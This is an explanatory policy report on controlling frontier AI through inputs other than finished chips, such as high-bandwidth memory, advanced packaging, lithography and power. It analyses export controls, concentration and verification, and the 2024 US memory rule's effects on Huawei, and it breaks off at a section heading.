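# Controlling frontier AI without counting chips: memory, packaging, lithography service, power and talent

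## How AI accelerators are made and powered, and what a control point is

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at any given time. Companies train and run these models on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for that work. The largest data centers hold tens of thousands of them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best accelerators to China, and most proposals for governing frontier AI through hardware also begin by tracking finished chips. A government could instead watch or withhold something else that frontier AI depends on, such as the memory inside the accelerator, the upkeep of the machines that print its circuits, or the electricity it runs on. A control point, which policy writers often call a "chokepoint", is an input or step where a few actors could watch or stop everyone else.

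### From silicon to accelerator

One example is Rubin, an accelerator that NVIDIA planned to start shipping in the second half of 2026. The first step is design, which depends mostly on people. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists about 42,000 employees, including 31,000 in research and development. More than half of the engineers write software. NVIDIA owns no chip factories and relies on outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing.

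The computing happens on logic dies, which are pieces of silicon circuitry cut from a twelve-inch disc called a wafer. Lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto the coated wafer, other tools etch the pattern and deposit material, and the cycle repeats for each layer. Two types of lithography machine print the finest patterns: extreme ultraviolet (EUV) and the older, less advanced immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV). A factory can print finer patterns with immersion DUV by printing one layer in several passes. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made AI chips for Huawei this way, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

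Each wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies. A Rubin needs two, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that TSMC of Taiwan has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for logic chips this advanced. A plant that makes these chips needs process engineers to raise the yield (the share of units that work) and field engineers from the machine makers to keep the tools running.

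Other companies make the memory, in other factories. An accelerator can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so an expensive chip that relied on ordinary memory would be idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies, wired vertically through the silicon and placed right beside the processor. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that Rubin has room for eight stacks. Each is twelve dies high, and together they hold 288 gigabytes and move up to 22 terabytes a second, according to NVIDIA. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Engineers who can thin, stack and bond the dies without ruining them are scarce.

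Advanced packaging connects memory and logic. TSMC's main process for this, CoWoS, places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon used only to carry very short, dense wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. This step requires packaging and test engineers, and mistakes are costly because they can ruin both the logic and the memory already attached to it.

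Packaging is also a useful stage at which to count accelerators. It cannot begin until the memory stacks are on hand, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its start about eight weeks before a finished accelerator ships or sells, with a range of six to ten. An inspector at a packaging plant would therefore see an accelerator about two months before its buyer did, and very few companies do this work.

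The inputs differ in how much they are used outside AI. Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The rest of the logic dies went into products such as phones and personal computers. A restriction on HBM or CoWoS would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, whereas a general restriction on advanced logic would also affect many people unconnected to AI. The scarcest input also changes over time. Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded capacity. Memory then became the tighter limit, and Epoch AI expected that shortage to last through 2027.

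### From accelerator to grid

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet handle the later stages of assembly and testing. NVIDIA sells Rubin in racks of 72, which also contain other kinds of processors, network switches and liquid cooling. Most of this work has been in Asia, but some is moving to the United States. In April 2025 NVIDIA announced that TSMC had begun making the generation of NVIDIA chips before Rubin in Arizona, that Amkor and SPIL would package and test chips there, and that Foxconn and Wistron would build complete systems in Texas. The move brings more of the supply chain under American law, but it also makes control harder because more firms learn to do the packaging.

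The racks go to data centers owned by cloud companies, AI developers and specialist operators. Building a data center takes electricians, cooling specialists and network engineers, and running it takes technicians who replace what breaks. Before the site can draw power from the grid, the local utility or grid operator has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load, approve the connection, and often build new equipment. This process is called interconnection, and power-system engineers specialize in it. An operator that cannot wait for it may generate electricity on site.

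However, power is only a loose guide to computing. NVIDIA advertises software and cooling for Rubin systems that let an operator install up to 40% more accelerators within the same power budget. That figure is a vendor's best case, but a regulator still cannot determine how many chips a site holds from its exact megawatts alone.

### Why controls began with finished chips

Unlike code and data, which can be copied for almost nothing, an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and has to come from one of a handful of factories, so officials can count it, seize it or stop it at a border. They can also define it by its technical properties. The American rules for China use properties such as total processing performance and the speed of a chip's links to memory and to other chips, which an exporter can look up. Fixed thresholds encourage companies to design products that stay just below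 them, and NVIDIA designed chips for China to comply with the rules. The government then extended the rules to cover those chips, restricting the A800 and H800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also favor chips, preferring that a treaty verifier look for them rather than for secret data centers. A hidden data center may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so a verifier who watched only the giant ones could miss such a run. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor from the factory onward. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centers as a second, less reliable check.

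All this works best on chips that have not yet left the factory, because afterwards even the maker loses track of many of them. NVIDIA sells largely through distributors and system builders. In its filing for the quarter that ended in April 2026, it describes its revenue from indirect customers, who buy through these intermediaries, as an estimate, and warns that the final customer and the shipping address may be somewhere other than the direct buyer's headquarters. Billing records don't reliably show where the chips go either. Customers that invoice through Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of a single quarter's revenue in 2025, and Fortune (2025) quoted the company's statement that such products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". NVIDIA attributed 99% of the controlled data-center revenue it billed there to American customers, so the Singapore total is not evidence of smuggling.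 But nobody could find the chips from the invoices, and outsiders can only estimate how many can no longer be traced.

Smuggling certainly happens, though most of the details below are allegations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. In one, prosecutors allege that compliance staff from the server maker Super Micro recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, when the machines they saw were dummies and the real ones had gone to China. They also describe a recording, made just before the Commerce Department came to inspect, in which a broker and other people switch the machines' serial-number labels with the help of a hair dryer. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor NVIDIA is a defendant in the case. By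 October 2026, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in NVIDIA's checks on its buyers (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026).

A Chinese company can use advanced accelerators without importing them by renting time on them in a data center in Malaysia or Thailand. American rules did not restrict much of this business until late 2026. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centers overseas. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

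The Straits Times reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) that President Trump left that same day for the Philippines and China, where he was to meet President Xi Jinping. The timing alone does not show that diplomacy shaped the rule, but chip policy has changed so often that it is hard to plan around. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May the Trump administration said it would rescind it. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license to export the H20, which left NVIDIA with a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By August the government was granting licenses, and officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue. In February 2026 it licensed small quantities of the H200 for China. As of its spring filing, NVIDIA had earned nothing from those licenses and did not know whether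 Beijing would let the chips in.

These problems have drawn attention to inputs other than chips, but some of the problems justify that shift better than others. Poor tracing and smuggling are good reasons for it, because a lithography machine is much harder to hide than a server and keeps needing parts and service, just as a data center keeps needing power. Political reversals are a weaker reason, because an administration that relaxes a rule on chips can relax a rule on memory just as quickly.

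### Denial and verification

A control point can serve two purposes, denial and verification. Denial means keeping an input from a rival, usually through export controls (legal restrictions on sending goods, software, technology or services to particular countries, firms or uses). Verification means checking, well enough to convince a rival, that the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

Denial works only if the countries that control an input are willing to withhold it and the target cannot soon make it or buy it elsewhere. It does not require the target's consent or much knowledge of what the target is doing. For example, the US government can refuse to let Samsung sell memory to Huawei without learning anything about how Huawei uses the chips it already has.

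Verification needs a view of activity that the other side cannot fake. It needs no power over supply, so it can work where denial is hopeless. Nobody abroad could cut off a country that makes its own accelerators and generates its own electricity. But if that country signed an agreement, it could let inspectors count accelerators at its packaging plants and put cameras in its data centers, which might satisfy a rival. The difficulty is preventing fakery. If the prosecutors are right, the inspection that counted 2,107 servers was counting servers that did not work. Scher and Thiergart expect the cheating in a treaty to come from well-resourced governments, which can use more sophisticated methods than that. One method of verification they discuss has each chip report its location using a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

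It is unclear whether the two uses help or hinder each other on balance. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement for it to work. But a country under export controls also has a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which foreigners would have no right to inspect. NVIDIA argues that its exclusion from China has already helped its competitors there to grow. The company has billions of dollars at stake, which is a reason to discount its argument, but the incentive it describes is clear. An input's suitability for either use depends on how concentrated its supply is, how visible its use is and how slowly substitutes arrive.

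### The basic tools of export control

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of the relevant export rules. An export "ban" is usually a requirement to apply for a license, combined with a stated policy of refusing it, known as a "presumption of denial". The requirement may cover a whole country or only certain users and uses. For advanced chips and memory, it also applies to companies headquartered in a restricted country, wherever they buy. Licensing lets the government make exceptions without rewriting the rule and attach conditions to them. The H200 licenses, for example, require the chips to pass through the United States for inspection, where they incur a 25% import tariff.

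The Entity List names organizations to which controlled exports need a license that is hard to obtain. BIS added 140 organizations at once in December 2024. The list's weakness is that a listed company can buy through an unlisted one. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and other Chinese firms had continued to acquire American equipment through networks of shell companies and partners.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over where goods made abroad with American technology or equipment can be shipped. In 2020 it used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. In December 2024 it used the rule to restrict exports of South Korean memory, since Samsung and SK Hynix both rely on American tools. Another version, from the same month, covers chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment, which in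 practice could mean every chipmaking machine. It exempts exports from countries with equivalent controls.

American officials do not expect Chinese firms inside China to obey the export controls, according to CSIS. The rules bind companies in the United States and allied countries, which have a lot to lose if Washington catches them breaking the rules. BIS has only a few hundred people to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends heavily on those companies to check their own customers.

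## How to test whether an input can serve as a control point

The three tests for a control point (concentration, observability and substitution) draw on research into regulating computing power and on earlier work about how states exploit economic networks.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why a government might regulate AI through hardware instead of data, algorithms or people. Large clusters of chips are detectable, because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Hardware is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is also quantifiable, and a few companies dominate several steps of its supply chain. They rated computing power "high" on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent no higher than "medium" on any.

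Those ratings apply to computing power as a whole, so each input needs its own assessment. Sastry and colleagues also treat the slowness of new supply as part of concentration, but supply can grow quickly even when one country dominates a market. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when China curbed exports, American shelves emptied. Fishman (2026) recounts in *How to Fight an Economic War* that American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so China's market share gave it no lasting hold over its customers.

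### Watching and excluding

In political science, Farrell and Newman (2019) draw a distinction similar to the one between verification and denial. In *Weaponised interdependence*, they argue that networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because a service with many users attracts more. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

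A state may be able to use a network to gather information or to cut countries off, but not both. With its allies' agreement, the United States could do both through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, it could require companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for making them cut off whole countries. If a network's hubs are in several countries, those countries' governments may have to act together.

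A packaging plant resembles a hub because nearly every advanced accelerator passes through one, but it provides much less information than SWIFT does. SWIFT handles a stream of messages about its users' business, while a packaging plant handles each accelerator once and has no record of what the buyer later does with it. Watching, in Farrell and Newman's sense, is also a way to gather intelligence that doesn't require the target's agreement, whereas verification usually needs the cooperation of the party being inspected.

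A state that cuts others off from an input also hurts itself. Fishman counts an input as a true chokepoint only if the controlling country can hurt the target far more than itself. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) derives a similar condition from a formal model. In the model, a country has most power over another when the target depends heavily on one supply chain that the first country can disrupt, and the first country's own economy is diversified.

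### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index is now best known from merger cases, but *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) points out that the economist Albert Hirschman devised it to measure the power of nations.

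Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI's inputs on this scale, using figures as of July 2026. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography machines about 10,000. Three firms with 57%, 22% and 21% of the market would produce the memory score (3,249 + 484 + 441). The packaging score is TSMC's 90% share squared, excluding its small competitors.

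These scores depend on how the market is defined. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so a market defined as CoWoS will look like a near-monopoly. A designer willing to rework a chip for another company's packaging has more choice than a score of 8,100 suggests. The EUV score also follows from defining the market as EUV alone, and SMIC has made AI chips without EUV.

For a control point, the number of governments matters as much as the number of firms. If the two South Korean memory makers count as one supplier and Micron as another, the memory score rises from 4,174 to about 6,600. That grouping is rough, because headquarters and factories are often in different countries. Micron is American but makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. The US government also claims authority over Korean memory through the foreign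 direct product rule. A more practical measure is the smallest number of governments that could stop about 90% of supply. If each firm is assigned to the country of its headquarters, that number is one for EUV machines (the Netherlands), one for CoWoS (Taiwan) and two for high-bandwidth memory (South Korea and the United States).

The threshold has to be high because a small alternative supplier can remove much of a controller's power. Clayton and colleagues argue that control of 95% of an input gives far more leverage than control of 85%. Their formal model, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), measures power from spending shares and the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily buyers switch between suppliers as relative prices change. In a simple model of this type, a buyer that loses suppliers accounting for a share s of its spending sees the effective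 cost of the input multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity and is greater than 1. If σ is 3, losing suppliers with 85% of spending multiplies the cost by about 2.6, and losing suppliers with 95% multiplies it by about 4.5.

Clayton and colleagues suggest that an alternative source with 10% of the world market can be enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. China's economy is larger, so a supplier with a tenth of the world's memory output might still leave it well short. The test should compare the supply a target could still obtain with the amount it needs.

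### Measuring observability

Inputs differ in what an observer can see. A cloud company's billing records show which accelerators a customer rented and for how long. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable today. But each company has records only for its own customers, and a developer with its own data center may have no cloud bills. An electricity meter measures a site's total power but doesn't show whether it was used for AI training or something else, such as a climate simulation.

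One useful measure is therefore coverage, the share of all relevant activity that the observer can see. Another is the error rate, for both missed violations and false alarms. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be innocent if violations are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 computing jobs break an agreement, and the software correctly classifies 95% of the violations and 95% of the innocent jobs. It would flag nine or ten violations, along with about 50 innocent jobs.

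How well an input can be monitored also depends on who is monitoring it and whose consent they need. A government can compel reports from companies under its own laws and ask allies to do the same. It can photograph a rival's buildings from space without permission, but it needs the rival's consent to inspect them from inside. It may also be unable to show others evidence that comes from a secret source.

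Ansari finds that the hardware tools most needed to check compliance with a treaty are the least developed. For example, a secure meter built into each chip might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, with more manufacturers to persuade and more factories to inspect.

### Measuring substitution

Three quantities describe how well a target can do without an input: the years until it has a replacement, the replacement's performance penalty, and the target's stockpile divided by its yearly use. For example, a country that uses 4 million memory stacks a year and has 2 million in storage would run out in six months if it lost all outside supply and made none itself. If its own factories made 1 million stacks a year, the stockpile would only have to cover the other 3 million and would last eight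 months. If a full replacement were three years away, the country would face a little over two years of shortage.

The target may also prepare before a restriction takes effect, as Chinese companies reportedly did by stockpiling memory in late 2024. Fishman argues against tightening controls step by step because each step gives the target time to adapt. Replacement took American mask makers months, while a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production.

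The performance penalty of using a substitute is best measured on the finished accelerator. Memory that is half as fast may not make an accelerator half as useful, because some calculations depend less on memory than others. If a substitute works but wastes electricity or silicon, the penalty is a higher cost per calculation, which a government may be willing to pay.

An input's price is a poor guide to how much harm its loss would do. As Akimitsu explains, a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would hardly matter, but a manufacturer that needs gallium and cannot get any has to stop production. By Epoch AI's estimates, packaging made up about 16% of the leading designers' spending on components in 2025, so doubling its price would have added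 only about 16% to the total, but without packaging there would have been no accelerators.

### Which input limits output

A simple model shows what happens when factories have to combine inputs in fixed proportions:

output = min(logic/a, memory/b, packaging/c)

Here a, b and c are the amounts of logic, memory and packaging that each finished accelerator needs, and "min" means the smallest of the three results. The input that gives the smallest result is the binding constraint.

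Suppose each accelerator needs eight memory stacks. The industry has 8 million stacks, enough packaging for 1.5 million accelerators and enough logic for 2 million. Memory limits output to 1 million accelerators, so some packaging and logic capacity goes unused. A 25% cut in memory leaves 6 million stacks and lowers output to 750,000. A 25% cut in packaging leaves capacity for 1.125 million accelerators, so output stays at 1 million. Packaging capacity would have to fall by more than a third to reduce output.

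Whether an input can serve as a control point depends on current supply. If memory makers doubled production to 16 million stacks, packaging would become the binding constraint and output would rise to 1.5 million accelerators. The same 25% cut in packaging would then reduce output by 375,000.

Real proportions are less rigid. A designer short of memory can put six stacks on each accelerator instead of eight, so 8 million stacks would supply about 1.33 million accelerators, each with less memory. The model therefore predicts the number of units better than the amount of useful computing. It is most reliable over a few months, before designers can change their products or factories can expand.

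### What limited accelerator production in 2024 and 2025

In May 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much logic, memory and packaging NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. As of June, the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* listed no later release.

The companies do not publish most of these figures, so Epoch AI inferred them. It estimated the number of accelerators from revenue and other sources, adjusted for inventories, and used each product's specifications and yields to calculate how many components they required. It assigned those components to the quarter in which factories probably used them. To estimate world supply, it divided TSMC's wafer revenue by estimated prices, interpolated between industry reports of CoWoS capacity, and scaled up memory makers' revenue by their market shares.

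| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Four designers' share of supply in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | about 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | about 87% |
| Leading-edge logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | about 10–11% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | not estimated |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | |

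The quarterly figures show that the binding constraint moved from packaging to memory. The four designers took 98–99% of CoWoS supply in late 2024 and early 2025, but only about 80–85% after TSMC expanded capacity. Their share of memory rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because newer accelerators carry much more. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 for the H200.

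Leading-edge logic was a weaker constraint because, although factories were busy, accelerator designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers. That may become harder as AI takes a larger share of those wafers. Epoch AI expects leading-edge logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years as accelerators such as Rubin move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process.

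An input is not necessarily scarce just because AI companies buy a high share of it. High-bandwidth memory has few uses outside AI, so AI companies would buy most of it even in a glut. American export controls also pushed the share up by removing Chinese buyers from the market. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, which is stronger evidence of a shortage. In *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from mid-2026, the industry newsletter techsoda still described memory as the binding constraint.

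The annual estimates are more reliable than the quarterly ones. In many of Epoch AI's simulations of early 2025, the four designers use more packaging than existed, which suggests an error in timing or capacity. Supply that the designers did not use is also hard to interpret because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, it could be idle capacity, purchases by companies such as Huawei and Microsoft, inventory held elsewhere or a mistake in the model. Epoch AI's separate estimate for 2025, which uses different assumptions about timing and inventories, puts the designers' share of packaging somewhat higher.

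Even rough figures can help an official apply a rule. American policy allows H200 sales to China only if they are shown not to reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI proposes in its documentation to test this condition with component data. The memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 49,000 B300s. If memory is what limits production, making more H200s for China could mean fewer new accelerators for American buyers, though selling H200s already in a warehouse would use no additional memory.

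### Why a shortage is not the same as a control point

A shortage shows where a small cut would lower output immediately, but not whether any government could impose the cut or how long its effect would last. By May 2026, for example, SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) had identified ABF substrates, the layered bases that connect a chip package to its circuit board, as another packaging bottleneck. Whether they could serve as a control point depends on who makes them and how soon others could start making them. Grid capacity in the United States is also scarce, but a foreign government has no obvious way to withhold it.

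Shortages can weaken a control point by bringing in new suppliers. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Apple has argued for limited use of Chinese memory in consumer electronics, according to CSIS. This would be conventional memory, which is easier to make than high-bandwidth memory, but the revenue could still help Chinese manufacturers improve.

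A control can also outlast a shortage. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. This eased the shortage, but TSMC still dominated the process and could have refused a customer. In the worked example, a 25% cut in packaging has no effect on the industry as a whole, but a country with no packaging produces no accelerators, however much spare capacity exists elsewhere. An official planning to deny an input should therefore put the target's supplies into the model, while one planning to slow the whole industry should use the world's. Verification does not require scarcity, since an inspector can count accelerators at a plant running below capacity.

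Suppliers are more willing to cooperate with export controls when their product is scarce. While memory is sold out, a manufacturer barred from selling to China can sell the same stacks to an American company. Once supply catches up, each refused order is more likely to mean lost revenue, so the manufacturer has more reason to lobby against the rule.

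## Restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the United States barred most sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The ban has been in force for almost two years, which is long enough to compare its written terms with its effects.

### Why accelerators wait on memory

To run a language model, an accelerator repeatedly fetches the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training) from memory, and it can't calculate faster than they arrive. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's B300 can perform up to 13.5 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while its memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second. The chip therefore has to perform about 1,700 calculations on every byte to run at full speed.

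Writing a reply for one user involves far fewer calculations per byte than that. For each new word, the chip uses each weight about twice, once to multiply and once to add. A low-precision weight takes up half a byte, so the chip performs about four calculations per byte and is idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, because the chip can then fetch the weights once for all of them. In this simplified case, they would need more than 400 simultaneous users to keep the chip busy, and the chip must also read separate stored data for each conversation. Reading a user's prompt puts less demand on memory, because the chip can process all the prompt's words together.

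Memory bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the data rate of each. Ordinary memory connects to the processor across a circuit board, which has room for relatively few wires. A standard module has 64 data wires, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation on the B300, has 1,024. The stack can have so many because its dies send data down through vertical connections to a base die right beside the processor. These shorter wires also use less power. Each of the B300's eight stacks supplies about a terabyte a second.

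SK Hynix made the first HBM in 2013, but for years hardly anyone wanted it. Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019, according to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*, an analysis from the week of the American ban. HBM now makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron controlled 97% of HBM wafer production in early 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

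### What the December 2024 rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. A stack covering 100 square millimeters would reach the threshold at 200 gigabytes per second, a fifth of the bandwidth of each stack on a B300. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold.

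BIS used bandwidth density because a limit on each stack's total bandwidth would have let chip designers use more, smaller stacks instead. The definition also covers memory that doesn't follow industry technical standards, so a manufacturer can't escape the rule by changing its product's design and name.

Exporters need a license to send this memory to China, Macau or any of about two dozen other countries, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of those places, BIS refuses the license by default. If a company from elsewhere wants the memory for its own operations in China, BIS approves it by default. The foreign direct product rule extends these requirements to Samsung and SK Hynix without any new Korean law. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) argues that enforcement still depends on Korean cooperation, because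 Samsung has long sold large amounts of memory to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) allows some older memory with a density below 3.3 to go to China without a license. The 3.3 limit applies only to this exception, although CSIS gave it as the threshold for the whole rule. In practice, the exception covers HBM2, which dates from 2016, but nothing newer.

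The exception applies only if the exporter has its headquarters in the United States or a partner country, sells directly to the company that designed the chip, and ships the memory straight to the packaging plant. Distributors can't take part. In most cases, the finished package must also fall below the performance thresholds for restricted AI chips.

If the packaging plant belongs to a company from outside the United States and its partners, the plant must send the finished packages back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must stop further shipments until it can explain the discrepancy. For example, an exporter that sent out 100,000 stacks and got back packages containing 98,500 would have to stop. If it couldn't explain the discrepancy, it would have to report it to BIS within 60 days.

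This is a small verification scheme inside an export control, and 1% is a tight limit. Epoch AI assumes about 20% of Huawei's packages fail, and a plant with similar losses would far exceed the limit unless the exporter could account for the failures. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year.

Under the rule, if a package contains memory but its main function is processing, BIS classifies it by the performance of its processor, using the controls on finished chips. If the logic die only runs the memory, the package still counts as memory. BIS reasoned that the controls on finished chips were sufficient. That may be true for a powerful accelerator, which needs a license anyway, but a less powerful package can also contain a lot of fast memory. NVIDIA's H20 was one such package, and at first it needed no license for China.

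### How a month's notice supplied a year of production

BIS announced the rule on December 2, 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the memory controls until December 31. American officials had also been signaling for nine months that controls were coming. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month before the controls took effect. Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks:

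(6 million + 7 million) ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million accelerators

Patel and colleagues had published the same total five months earlier, so the two accounts are probably not independent. They attribute 11.4 million stacks to direct sales by Samsung and the rest to other suppliers and routes. Separately, TrendForce reports that industry sources told CSIS that Huawei estimated its stored HBM at a year's worth of production. That also implies a large stockpile, but it is too vague to confirm the 13 million.

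The calculation above assumes that every package works. If 20% fail, each working 910C uses up ten stacks on average, and 13 million stacks yield 1.3 million accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and estimates that production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million of them. It expects Huawei to use up the remaining 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, in 2026.

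The 7 million stacks from the final month alone could supply 875,000 accelerators, or 700,000 after packaging failures. Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators of all kinds in 2025, so Chinese buyers got roughly enough memory for a year of Huawei's production during the 29 days of notice. Samsung had that much to sell partly because it was struggling to qualify its newest memory with NVIDIA. SK Hynix and Micron had already sold most of their output for the following year and could not have filled so many orders.

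BIS delayed compliance to give companies time to classify their products and prepare, but parts of the same rule took effect the day it was announced. BIS could have required licenses for memory immediately and exempted only goods already in transit. That might have prevented most of the last-minute purchases, but Chinese companies had already bought 6 million stacks in anticipation.

Preventing those would have required more secrecy or a quicker decision. AI Frontiers argues that the United States should act faster, even if not all its allies have agreed. This is legally feasible for memory because American rules already cover the Korean manufacturers, but those manufacturers would bear much of the cost. China accounted for about 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024, according to Wang.

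### What happened to Chinese production

The rule made almost all of that trade illegal, and recorded Chinese demand then collapsed. That is one reason the four leading American designers were taking nearly all the world's HBM by the end of 2025.

The fall in recorded purchases probably overstates the rule's effect. Wang estimated that Chinese accelerators used only about 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, so much of what Samsung sold to China that year must have gone into storage. Buyers with large stockpiles would have ordered less in 2025 even without the rule. Some controlled memory has also continued to reach China illegally, and sales records do not include it.

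Production is a better guide. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would make 805,000 accelerators that year, and that it could have made 1.175 million with enough memory for all its advanced logic dies. For 2026, they expected Huawei to make more than 5 million if memory were plentiful, but only about 300,000 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM. In trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which also suggested that memory was the binding constraint.

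The forecast for 2026 now looks too low. Patel and colleagues, who favor tighter controls, doubted that Huawei could reach 1 million accelerators without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million:

| Accelerator | Memory | Estimated 2026 production |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
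| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative. The largest number in the table is for Huawei's 950PR, which uses no HBM. Huawei designed it for reading prompts, the part of a language model's work that needs the least bandwidth, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C, at half the speed. The 950DT, which Huawei intends for writing replies, uses the same logic dies as the 950PR with memory two and a half times as fast.

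The rule therefore did not stop Huawei from making accelerators, but it appears to have limited half of them to a narrower role. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide as much computing power as 880,000 NVIDIA H100s, less than 4% of what NVIDIA will produce. Memory accounts for only part of that gap, because each Huawei chip is also much slower at calculation.

### What the price of memory can prove

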